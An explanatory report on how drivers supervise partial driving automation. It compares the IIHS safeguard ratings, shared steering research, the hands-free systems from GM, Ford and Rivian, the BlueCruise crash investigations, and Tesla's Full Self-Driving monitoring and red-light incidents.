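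The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, defines driver confirmation for automatic lane changes in its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024). The driver must perform a deliberate action that is specific to the manoeuvre and cannot be confused with normal driving. Tapping the accelerator would probably not count. Acceptable actions include using the turn signal, pressing a button and turning to glance over the shoulder. The glance is the most useful of these because the driver confirms by doing part of the safety check. A city version might require the driver to look both ways before the car pulls away from a stop sign, although a camera would only show where the driver's head and eyes were pointing.

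### How shared steering works

Shared steering, which IIHS calls cooperative steering, keeps the lane centring on while the driver turns the wheel. A simplified model shows what the driver feels. When the driver holds the wheel steady at an angle θ, the torque the driver has to supply is:

T_driver = T_road + k(θ − θ_system)

T_road is the resistance from the tyres and the steering gear, and θ_system is the lane centring's target angle. The stiffness k sets how hard the system pulls the wheel back for each degree the wheel is away from that target.

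As an illustration, suppose a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees further than the system's target to give a cyclist more room, and T_road is 1 newton-metre (N·m). With k at 0.1 N·m per degree, the driver must apply 2 N·m, twice the effort of steering unaided. With k at 0.3, the driver must apply 4 N·m and may feel that the steering is resisting them. With k close to zero, the driver feels hardly any help.

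By contrast, a system that switches off sets k to zero once the driver's torque passes a threshold. If the threshold is 3 N·m, the driver is pushing that hard when the resistance suddenly falls to 1 N·m or less, and the wheel can turn further than the driver intended. Autopilot behaved much like this in NHTSA's investigation. After the system switches off, the driver has no lane centring until it comes back on.

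*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes systems from some carmakers that resist strongly when the driver first turns the wheel, then rapidly reduce the resistance as the driver keeps turning. In the model, k starts high and shrinks. Reducing the resistance this way makes the change of control smoother, especially for a driver who has just put their hands back on the wheel. Nobody has yet worked out how much resistance best makes drivers feel that they are steering together with the system.

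Shared steering lets the driver act but usually does not require it. Mueller and colleagues point out that most current systems allow drivers to steer but require them only to keep their hands on the wheel or turn it occasionally.

### What 1,260 owners said they would do

Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan vehicles for IIHS between August 2023 and March 2024, in nearly equal groups. At the time, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise switched off lane centring. Super Cruise turned it back on only after the driver had re-centred the car.

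The owners first watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, then said how their own car would respond. In all four groups, most thought the system would stay on, and few thought it would switch off completely. So most Tesla and GM owners were wrong about a basic feature of a system they used regularly.

They then watched three videos of a car driving itself in the left lane of a Virginia interstate. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car passed a pickup that was towing a trailer close to the lane line. In the third, the pickup first swerved in and out of its lane as if the driver were losing control. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

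| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side, empty road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Would steer to one side, swerving pickup | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would have no hands on the wheel, swerving pickup | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

After adjusting for what people said they would do without the system, Mueller and colleagues found that Ford and Nissan owners were 26% to 36% more likely to want to steer to one side, depending on the video. In the video with the swerving pickup, they were also 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel, after adjustment for how often they usually drove hands-free. The unadjusted difference is only about 5 percentage points, because roughly nine in ten owners of every brand said they would have at least one hand on the wheel. On the empty road, hand use did not differ significantly.

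This evidence does not show that shared steering makes driving safer. The owners said what they would do after watching a video that alerted them that something was happening. A driver who has been staring at a quiet road for half an hour may not notice the pickup. The survey also did not measure how quickly or how well anyone steers, and moving to one side of the lane is only sometimes safer.

The owners also chose their cars, and people who like to steer may prefer a Ford or a Nissan. The adjustments can remove only part of that difference. It is also odd that steering design would affect drivers who mostly believe they have the same design. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the influence is largely implicit, so drivers learn from how the steering feels without being able to describe it. That is possible, but differences between the buyers would produce the same pattern.

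Only 13% to 18% of each group surveyed said they preferred to be involved in steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle things on its own. This may be the survey's most discouraging result for shared steering.

### Sharing control or handing it over

Researchers disagree about whether the driver and the system should steer together or use traded control, in which only one steers at a time and control passes between them. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink set out both positions in a 2023 debate in the journal *Ergonomics*, which Mueller and colleagues draw on.

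In several studies that Mueller and colleagues cite, drivers responded sooner and made smaller corrections when their hands were already on the wheel, which supports shared steering. Drivers can also feel adjustments through the wheel that are too small to see. If a small correction switches the system off, drivers who want to keep using it have a reason not to make the correction.

Advocates of a clean handover worry about mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about whether the system is on. A driver who steers around a pothole and thinks lane centring has switched off could be surprised when it pulls the car back. A system that always switches off when the driver steers should avoid this.

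The survey weakens that argument, since most owners of the systems that switched off did not know their systems did this. The 111 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA linked to accidental steering overrides weaken it further. But in those cases Autopilot handed over only the steering and left cruise control on, which is especially confusing. The recall's option to turn off all of Autopilot at once is simpler, but whether it works better than shared steering is still unclear.

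Keeping hands on the wheel does not guarantee that a driver will act in time either, as the test-track collisions described earlier show. Shared steering may help a driver act faster without helping them realise that they need to act.

Mueller and colleagues see straight roads as a major barrier to shared steering, because the driver has little to do on them beyond tiny adjustments. On city streets, parked vans, cyclists and potholes give the driver a reason to steer every few seconds, and a system that switched off each time would be close to useless. But many errors in the city are wrong decisions about whether to go, and the driver usually has to brake to correct them. Braking switches the support off completely in all four systems in the survey, including those with shared steering.

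### Mercedes-Benz's city system

Mercedes-Benz has built shared steering into MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system for city streets that follows a navigation route through highway exits, turns and traffic lights. After a ride in Germany, Driving Vision News (2026) reported that neither steering nor pressing the accelerator necessarily switches it off. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System*, a company representative says that steering against the system takes no more effort than ordinary driving. For that to be true in the model above, k would have to fall almost to zero when the driver turns the wheel.

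Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel in the city, according to UA.News' *Mercedes-Benz to launch urban driver assistance system in 2027*. The check may be looser in practice. Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* reports that drivers have to touch the wheel occasionally and get a visual warning, then a beep, if they don't.

In November 2026, the system was on sale only in China, where Mercedes-Benz introduced it with the new CLA sedan. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports that Germany approved it that month under UN Regulation No 171, which also governs whether the driver or the car may start a manoeuvre. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were to get it from December. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven)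 reports that early access in the United States was due to begin in California in December. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* gives the first half of 2027 as the date of the general launch in Germany and the United States.

The public evidence on how well drivers supervise it consists of short press drives. Jalopnik's reviewer, whose travel Mercedes-Benz paid for, intervened twice in about an hour in San Francisco. First the car pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped bus without enough room to return to its lane before the intersection. Later it stopped in the middle of a street for a nonexistent stop sign. Both times the reviewer drove out of the situation without switching the system off.

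That suggests the steering works as Mercedes-Benz intends when the driver is alert, and a journalist looking for faults on a first drive is about as alert as a driver gets. Two interventions cannot show whether an owner would catch the bus error after six months of uneventful commuting.

Keeping the system on may also make it harder for the driver to tell when the car has resumed steering. Researchers will find these two corrections harder to study too, because datasets such as ADAS-TO identify takeovers by when the automation disengages and would miss them. The accelerator calls for particular caution. Mercedes-Benz's representative told InsideEVs that the company wanted to let a "more aggressive driver" step in without penalty when the car was too slow, and McGee was using the accelerator in much the same way at Key Largo.

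### What the IIHS ratings reward

IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. A system with fewer than 10 demerits is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and anything higher poor. Three of the seven categories cover what the driver is required or allowed to do.

| Category | Good | Poor | Most demerits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic lane changes | The driver starts or confirms every one, or the car makes none | The car can change lanes on its own | 5 |
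| Moving off after a stop in traffic | Only within 2 minutes, and only if the driver is looking ahead or the stop was under 10 seconds | The car meets neither the time limit nor the attention requirement | 5 |
| Shared steering | Lane centring stays on while the driver steers | Lane centring goes off and the driver has to reactivate it | 10 |

In the steering test, the driver moves the car gently to within 30 centimetres of the lane line, holds it there for at least 5 seconds and lets go. A system that suspends lane centring and restores it within 3 seconds gets 3 demerits if it communicates the change clearly and 6 if it doesn't.

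Together these categories account for at most 20 of 160 possible demerits. A system that failed all of them but was otherwise perfect would still be rated acceptable. But the 10 demerits for switching off when the driver steers are enough alone to rule out a good rating, while a system that changes lanes by itself can still get one.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that 11 of 14 systems were rated poor, one each from GM and Nissan was marginal, and Lexus's Teammate was acceptable. Most systems did better on driver involvement than on anything else. Only GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving changed lanes without driver input, and only Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems switched off lane centring when the driver steered. Super Cruise still finished ahead of both Ford systems, which share steering with the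 driver, because the ratings give much more weight to monitoring, emergency procedures and features such as seat belts. Tesla's results predate its December 2023 recall.

IIHS does not appear to have published newer safeguard ratings. Its news items from May to July 2026 cover other subjects, such as vans and the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars.

None of the criteria depends on the type of road. The protocol covers systems that work "under highway driving conditions", and IIHS tests them on flat, straight roads with clear lane markings. It has no test for traffic lights or turns, so a car that waits for the driver's confirmation at every intersection scores no better for it than one that crosses on its own. The test most relevant to city streets is for moving off after a stop, because a pedestrian may have stepped in front of the car while the driver was looking down. IIHS runs this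 test with only another vehicle ahead.

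## Hands-free systems tied to approved roads: Super Cruise, BlueCruise and Rivian

Hands-free systems, unlike shared steering, let the driver release the wheel, but only on roads the carmaker has approved and only while a camera can see that the driver is watching the road. General Motors (GM) introduced this approach in 2017 with Super Cruise, and Ford's BlueCruise works similarly. Rivian, which makes electric trucks and SUVs, has since extended hands-free driving to almost any road with clear lane lines.

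Limiting the system to approved roads means drivers don't have to judge which roads are suitable, which the test near Schiphol suggested they often get wrong. The system needs a camera to monitor the driver because a torque sensor can't do this when nobody is holding the wheel.

### How Super Cruise works

Drivers can use Super Cruise hands-free only on roads GM has mapped. GM uses vehicles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light beams, to build a detailed three-dimensional map of each road, according to its *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026). A customer's car compares this map with what its own sensors detect to find its position down to the lane.

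While Super Cruise is steering, a light bar on the steering wheel glows green. It pulses blue when the driver steers, according to Buick, a GM brand. A camera tracks the driver's head position and gaze.

The reminders follow the usual American three-stage sequence. The green bar flashes first. Then it flashes red, with beeps or a vibrating seat, and the car coasts until the driver takes the wheel. The last stage adds a spoken instruction before the car stops in its lane, and an adviser from OnStar, GM's emergency-call service, calls the car, according to Cadillac. In the 2018 version, a lockout followed.

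The red light can also mean that the car has reached a system limit. GM's *Super Cruise 101* lists road markings hidden by weather or construction and a driver who isn't looking as possible causes of the light. Using one signal for both is probably sensible, since the driver has to take the wheel either way. A single signal works less well at intersections, where the driver also has to work out whether to stop.

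Super Cruise uses its map to alert the driver to take control when the car approaches a stoplight, stop sign, railroad crossing or pedestrian crossing, according to GM's GMC brand. TechPlugged's *GM’s Super Cruise will cover 400,000 miles of North American roadways* reports that the alert comes 350 to 500 metres before the junction, depending on the car, but the article is a weak source because it rewrites press coverage. At 55 mph (89 km/h), a car covers 350 metres in about 14 seconds. Drivers usually need 1 to 3 seconds to respond to a takeover request, so there is time to look up, take the wheel and read the light.

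A driver who ignores the alert should get the same sequence as an inattentive driver, which ends with the car stopping in its lane. GM designed that stop for unresponsive drivers. Its description doesn't include stopping at the line for a red light, so the car could stop well short of the intersection or inside it.

### From freeways to roads with intersections

In 2018, Super Cruise worked only on freeways with ramps, a much tighter limit than Tesla put on Autopilot (Fortune, 2018). GM has since relaxed that limit in stages.

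| When | Approved roads in the US and Canada | What GM added |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 130,000 miles | Limited-access freeways only |
| End of 2019 | Over 200,000 miles | Divided roads with some intersections and traffic controls |
| 2022 | 400,000 miles | Undivided state and federal highways |
| From February 2024 | Over 600,000 miles | Minor highways between small towns |

The last figure is uncertain. GM (2024) originally announced about 750,000 miles, but GM's copy of the announcement now gives "over 600,000", with no explanation. J.D. Power's *GM Super Cruise Review* also gives more than 600,000 miles as of February 2025.

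GM made the important change in 2019, when it first approved roads with intersections for Super Cruise. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, had praised the original restriction to closed highways, but the new roads did not concern him because he thought the system's driver monitoring was strong enough. His argument relies on the camera for some of the protection that the map used to provide.

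By 2024, GM considered the system ready for some roads with intersections and crossing traffic, according to AP's *GM is nearly doubling the road miles* (2024). Traffic controls are easier to handle than side roads because GM can mark each control on the map. On US 441, where the Delray Beach crash happened, a side road or driveway joined about every 240 metres, so an alert that started 350 metres before each one would never stop. GM can either leave such a road off the map or let the car drive past side roads and rely on the driver to notice a truck pulling out. GMC's list of alerts covers crossings, lights and signs, but it's unclear what happens where only the joining traffic has a stop sign.

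In 2021, GM announced Ultra Cruise, a system more capable than Super Cruise and meant for door-to-door hands-free trips. By early 2024, GM had dropped it and planned to move its functions into Super Cruise, according to InsideEVs' *GM’s Super Cruise Now Works On 750,000 Miles Of Roads*. GM doesn't seem to have explained the decision in any detail. In an analyst's note, *General Motors Almost Doubles Super Cruise Coverage*, Hodgson (2024) connects the decision to cost pressure across the industry and doubts that detailed mapping can scale.

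GM now plans an "eyes-off" version for 2028, starting on highways. Drivers will be able to look away while the system is on, so they won't have to supervise it. This avoids the problem of keeping drivers attentive on easy roads, but the problem remains on harder ones.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

Ford allows hands-free driving only in what it calls Blue Zones, limited-access highways with detailed maps and suitable lane widths and curves. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) calls this restriction beneficial. But with hands on the wheel, drivers of the 2022 Mustang Mach-E could use BlueCruise on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph (182 km/h). The plaintiffs' experts in the Key Largo case were therefore only partly right to present Ford as a company that confines its system by road.

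In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars within nine days. Neither the drivers nor the Mach-Es braked or steered to avoid the crashes.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Interstate 10, at night | Interstate 95, at night, in a work zone |
| Speed | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
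| Deaths | The driver of the stationary car | The drivers of two stationary cars |
| Last reminders to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Gaze in the last 5 seconds, as the car recorded it | Mostly on the centre screen | On the road throughout |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, his gaze alternated between the screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). BlueCruise gave a reminder after a driver looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the timer, so the system classed him as attentive until the crash.

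The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, above Euro NCAP's cumulative limit of 10 seconds. A system applying that limit might have warned him again. However, Euro NCAP's protocol restarts the count once the driver looks at the road for two seconds, and the records don't show whether he did that between the reminders.

In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, and the NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone. A cabin camera image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver in the same model look at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windshield. The camera was on the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not see anything between the wheel and the windshield.

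The cars' failure to brake was partly by design. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because at long range the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake needlessly. Emergency braking has no such cut-off, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to react in such conditions. Drivers on fast highways therefore had to be ready to brake for any stationary vehicle themselves, and the owner's manual did not explain this limit of the cruise control.

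The NTSB recommended that Ford:

- warn drivers about short glances that add up over time
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it
- time its reminders to keep drivers' eyes off the road as little as possible
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use
- restrict how far above the speed limit the car will go (its speed-limiting cruise control was optional, and drivers could set it up to 20 mph over)

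It also recommended that NHTSA require similar monitoring in every new Level 2 car. The NTSB can't compel either of them to act.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as CNN reported, and that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". The reply is compatible with the findings, because the NTSB was criticising the design of the monitoring, which had worked as Ford intended. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time.

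Both crashes happened on highways Ford had approved. They don't show how often hands-free drivers fail to supervise on city streets, and two crashes are too few to estimate a rate even for highways. The braking problem is the least relevant to city driving, since the 65 mph cut-off wouldn't apply at those speeds.

The monitoring problems would carry over to any road, and better maps would not fix them. The camera would miss a phone on top of the wheel at 30 mph just as it does at highway speed, and on a street the driver has less time to recover. Ford's system also counted a driver as watching the road only when looking through the windshield, and treated a look through either side window as looking away. On a city street, it could warn a driver who was waiting for a gap in cross traffic but not one who was reading a message.

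### Rivian's hands-free driving on ordinary streets

In December 2025, Rivian released Universal Hands-Free for its second-generation R1 vehicles. Its previous system covered about 135,000 miles of divided highways, according to Edmunds' *Rivian's New Autonomous Driving Tech Is Boring*. *Rivian rolls out new ‘Universal Hands-Free’ driving feature* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that the new one works on more than 3.5 million miles of highways and surface streets in the United States and Canada, as long as the lane lines are visible. Rivian did this by ending its reliance on high-definition maps, according to InsideEVs. Where the system can be used now depends mostly on whether the car's sensors can detect the lines.

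Rivian says the system "will not stop or slow down" for traffic lights or stop signs. Its release notes, as copied on the unofficial site Rivian Roamer, add that notifications "may appear" at lights and signs, so a driver can't rely on them. The system also doesn't make turns or follow a navigation route, though it resumes after the driver signals and turns by hand.

The driver has to stop the car wherever a signal or sign requires it. The car responds to the speed of the traffic around it, so it should stop behind another car that stops at a red light. If there is no car ahead, it will drive through the same light at its set speed. A driver who has watched the car stop smoothly at nine red lights in a row might half forget that it was responding to the cars ahead rather than the lights.

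At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car needs about 67 metres to stop with comfortable braking at 3 m/s², or 25 metres with hard braking at 8 m/s². A driver who hasn't started to brake 67 metres from the stop line has about two seconds left to start braking hard and still stop at the line. A five-second gaze limit like Ford's would allow the driver to look away for that whole time.

Having no hands on the wheel matters more when the car makes a steering error than when the driver only needs to brake. *UHF Universal Hands-Free decided to switch lanes*, an owners' forum post by SLVRon, describes approaching a green light where a left-turn lane had recently been added. The car moved into the new lane unasked, and the driver had to pull it back. In *Universal Hands-Free can kill you! (If you don't read release notes)*, another owner, Rade, describes keeping one foot ready to brake and one hand ready to grab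 the wheel. These anecdotes don't show how common such errors are, but Rade's habit seems wise, even if it gives up much of the comfort of hands-free driving. InsideEVs expects the feature to be of little use on dense city streets.

### Frequent handovers and rare ones

There is a reasonable case for selling a hands-free system that ignores red lights, because the rule is simple (the driver must respond to every one) and constant practice should guard against misplaced trust. The San Antonio driver, by contrast, got little practice, because his car handled almost everything and the one thing it could not handle came up rarely and without warning.

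A simple comparison shows when frequent handovers are safer. Take only the red lights that a car reaches with nobody ahead. If the car never stops for them and the driver misses a fraction m, then m is also the fraction of lights it runs. Now suppose a better system stops by itself but fails at a fraction q of the lights, and the driver misses a fraction r of those failures. That car runs a fraction q × r. Leaving every stop to the driver is safer only if:

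m < q × r

If the better system fails at one light in 1,000 and its driver, out of practice, misses half of those failures, the car and driver together miss one light in 2,000. A driver who makes every stop would have to miss fewer than that to do better, which an attentive person might manage. If the system fails at only one light in 100,000, then even if its driver misses every failure, the driver who makes every stop would have to miss fewer than one in 100,000 to do better. Frequent handovers therefore make sense for a system that is bad at traffic lights, but lose their advantage as the system improves. There seem to be no published figures for any of these three rates in these cars, and experiments on repeated takeover requests have tested only parts of the question.

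GM's version should keep m lower than Rivian's, because the car announces each handover well in advance. But drivers may come to wait for the announcement, as they might with Tesla's confirmation prompts. Maps also go out of date. In Philadelphia, the latest available Ford map still had the 55 mph limit from before the roadworks. If GM's map doesn't yet include a new traffic light, a Super Cruise driver may get no alert there.

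## Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on American city streets

Tesla's city-street system tries to handle traffic lights, stop signs and turns by itself, a job that Rivian's system leaves to the driver. It doesn't need the confirmation that Tesla's 2020 traffic-light feature required, and the driver has to catch its mistakes. In the earlier comparison of red lights, this system has the low failure rate q, so a lot depends on r, the share of its failures that the driver misses.

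Tesla released its city-street driving feature in October 2020 to a small group of employees and customers, as part of a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD). In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) described the feature as extending Autopilot's route-following to ordinary streets, so that the car could drive to a destination the driver chose. Tesla called it a beta, but NHTSA pointed out that people were using it on public roads. Tesla renamed it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in spring 2024. It has been a Level 2 system since its release.

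### The list Tesla gave California

California requires a permit for testing driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had been asking Tesla about its plans since late 2019, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Tesla argued that the feature, then called City Streets, was not autonomous because it could not do the whole job of driving, and it had to describe the software's limits to support that argument.

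It did so in a letter that EV Pulse dates to 20 November 2020. PlainSite, a group that publishes legal documents, obtained the correspondence, and Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never* quotes the main passage. Tesla named these as things the system might not recognise or respond to:

- static objects and road debris
- emergency vehicles
- construction zones
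- large intersections without signals or signs, where several roads meet
- occlusions (anything hidden behind something else)
- bad weather
- "complicated or adversarial vehicles" in the car's path
- unmapped roads

Tesla also told the DMV that drivers could not rely on an alert, because the car gives no warning in some situations where the driver has to intervene. In the terms used here, Tesla was telling the DMV to expect system failures as well as system limits.

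Some hazards, such as roadworks and heavy rain, are usually obvious in time for the driver to switch the system off. Debris, a fire engine or another car driving erratically can appear without warning, and the driver then has to work out within a second or two whether the system has detected it. Occlusions are the hardest because the driver can't see a hidden pedestrian either and has to slow the car down in advance.

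The list is also much harder for drivers to act on than Rivian's simple rule about red lights. Tesla's system may steer correctly around one set of traffic cones and fail at the next, and a failure surprises drivers more after a run of successes.

Tesla has since replaced much of the 2020 software, so the list does not describe what the system misses today. In December 2020, Tesla told the California DMV that it did not expect detection to improve enough to shift responsibility from the driver to the car, and that the final release would still be Level 2, as Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* reports. But Elon Musk was publicly predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. When the DMV asked about this in March 2021, Tesla's Autopilot engineer CJ Moore replied that Musk's claim did not match engineering reality, according to a memo in the California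 DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021).

On the same call, Tesla said that a higher level of automation would need something like one or two million miles between driver interventions. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 77 years to cover one million. A system that made one serious mistake every 10,000 miles would be a hundred times too unreliable to leave unsupervised, but that driver would see a mistake only about once every nine months. As the software improves, it has to pass through this range, where the driver is still necessary but rarely has to intervene.

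### How Tesla selected and checked its drivers

Tesla carefully chose the first drivers who would supervise the system, but later sold it to anyone with a compatible car. It tightened its monitoring of drivers for about three years, then loosened it. The table draws on Tesla's release notes, its dealings with regulators and Musk's public statements.

| When | Software | What changed |
|---|---|---|
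| October 2020 | First pilot | Tesla picks the users; the car checks for torque on the wheel |
| March 2021 | Before beta 8.3 | Tesla expands the pilot and removes some inattentive drivers |
| May 2021 | 2021.4.15.11 | The cabin camera starts detecting inattention |
| October 2021 | Beta 10.2 | Owners can qualify through a driving score |
| November 2022 | Beta 10.69 | Any North American buyer of the package can use it |
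| December 2023 | 2023.44.30 | The Autopilot recall adds stricter checks and one-week suspensions |
| June 2024 | 12.4 | The camera replaces routine wheel reminders |
| December 2025 | 14.2.1 | Musk says the car permits texting in some traffic |

The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"* reports that in the first weeks of the pilot, Tesla phoned every user who was not an employee to explain how the car would behave and confirm that they understood their responsibilities. This was practical because there were so few of these users. By March 2021, Tesla employees had 753 of the pilot's 824 cars. All 824 cars combined had driven about 153,000 miles on the feature, or fewer than 190 miles per car on average.

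As Tesla prepared to double the size of the pilot, it told the California DMV that it was making a video for new participants. Existing users would refer many of them, and Tesla would vet them using insurance telematics (data on how their cars had been driven). Musk said that month that about 2,000 owners had the beta and that Tesla had revoked it for drivers who did not pay enough attention, International Business Times reported.

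The driving score applied the same idea on a larger scale. It counted hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely, collision warnings and Autopilot shutoffs triggered when the driver ignored its reminders. The first owners admitted this way had perfect scores. Four of those five measures describe how someone drives by hand. A smooth, patient driver is probably safer to trust with an unfinished system, but driving smoothly is poor evidence that someone will keep watching a car that rarely requires them to intervene.

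In November 2022, Tesla dropped the score requirement. By 2026 the system cost $99 a month, half its price before April 2024, and Tesla had reportedly ended outright sales, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). An owner can now decide on impulse to subscribe for a month of holiday driving and take on the job of supervising the system.

Tesla therefore had to rely on checks inside the car instead of selecting drivers. At first it used both the cabin camera, above the rear-view mirror, and the torque check, which measures force on the wheel. Drivers who repeatedly ignored reminders temporarily lost access, under rules like the strikeouts described earlier. Version 12.4 no longer required force on the wheel as long as the camera could detect that the driver was watching the road. When something hid the driver's eyes, the car went back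 to the torque check. Sunglasses initially triggered this too, but Tesla removed that limitation later in 2024.

Camera monitoring was arguably a better measure of attention than the torque check. George McGee could satisfy a torque check with his hands and still reach for his phone, and a camera might have detected that. In September 2025, NHTSA noted that Tesla's manuals still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, more than a year after the car had stopped routinely checking whether they did.

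Tesla next relaxed its monitoring of drivers' eyes. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was close to letting people text while the car drove. In December, he told a user on X that version 14.2.1 allowed it, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in almost every American state, even with a Level 2 system engaged. Tesla has not published the conditions under which the system allows phone use, so Musk's remark is the main evidence of what the software was meant to do.

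### What 103 owners told interviewers

Researchers led by Sina Nordhoff at Delft University of Technology interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and the FSD beta for *(Mis-)use of Standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023). The interviews are useful because users described both a highway system that mostly worked and a city system that often didn't.

Drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot as they gained experience, relaxing their eyes, hands and feet. Some let their minds wander, some hung weights on the steering wheel to defeat the torque check for hands on the wheel, and some reported falling asleep. The FSD beta, by contrast, needed constant supervision, which drivers found stressful and tiring because they had to be ready for the car to do the wrong thing at the worst moment. They did not think the torque check guaranteed safe use of either system.

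This fits ISO's suggestion that drivers stay vigilant when a system often needs them. The stress came from the system's mistakes, so if a later version makes far fewer, its drivers may come to behave on city streets as Autopilot users did on highways. This is a prediction, since nobody seems to have repeated the interviews with drivers of recent versions.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and some may have chosen not to mention falling asleep at the wheel. Early beta users had also passed some form of Tesla screening, so they may have been more careful than later subscribers.

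### Should the car remind drivers less?

Tesla's case for fewer reminders has merit. A torque check bothers attentive drivers whose hands are resting lightly on the wheel, and if they tug slightly too hard in response, the automated steering switches off. If a camera can show that the driver is watching the road, the torque check adds annoyance and very little information.

Musk has said that when the monitoring is strict, people switch the system off to send a message, steer with a knee while they type, and then switch it back on. If so, strict monitoring leads drivers to text in a car they are barely steering instead of one that is steering itself. Tesla also cites its collision statistics, which are discussed with the European approval.

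The argument about phones depends on how much more people text once the car allows it. Suppose texting with FSD on is a third as dangerous per minute as texting while driving by hand, and that until now everyone who texted switched the system off first. Allowing it then reduces the total risk only if drivers text less than three times as much as before. If it is a tenth as dangerous, the limit is ten times as much. Tesla has apparently published neither the relative risk nor the change in phone use, although only Tesla has the data to estimate both.

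A rule that allows phone use when traffic is undemanding would rely on the software's own detection of that traffic. If the software misses a red light or a stopped car, it could permit phone use just when the driver's attention is most valuable. This risk is greater on a city street than on an empty highway, where there is less to miss. On city streets, the rule seems hard to defend unless something other than the same cameras checks the system's assessment.

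How much attention drivers think the car needs also depends partly on what Tesla calls the system. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California DMV concluded that Tesla had used the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing. It gave Tesla a chance to correct this before imposing any penalty. By then, Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name.

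### Red lights and opposing lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed no one.

| What the car reportedly did | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
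|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light, or displayed the wrong signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered or tried to enter lanes for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

One report can involve several of these errors, so adding the rows together would count some reports more than once. In all six of Tesla's red-light reports, the car collided with other vehicles in the intersection, and four of the crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software repeatedly mishandled something about the place. A visitor would have had no reason to distrust the software at that light, though a commuter might have learned to. Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem there.

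These are allegations, mostly from owners, and NHTSA had not established what the software did in each case when it opened its investigation. They are still the most relevant American records on this subject, because the agency found that the behaviour was most frequent at intersections.

For a supervised car to run a red light, the software has to drive it into the intersection and the driver has to fail to stop it. Legally, the driver's error is the decisive one, and Tesla takes the same position. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, notes that the company has repeatedly told regulators and courts that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. But many drivers in the reports said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

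A driver can be at fault for not watching, and a design can also leave an attentive driver too little time to intervene. NHTSA is investigating the second possibility, asking whether the car's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision".

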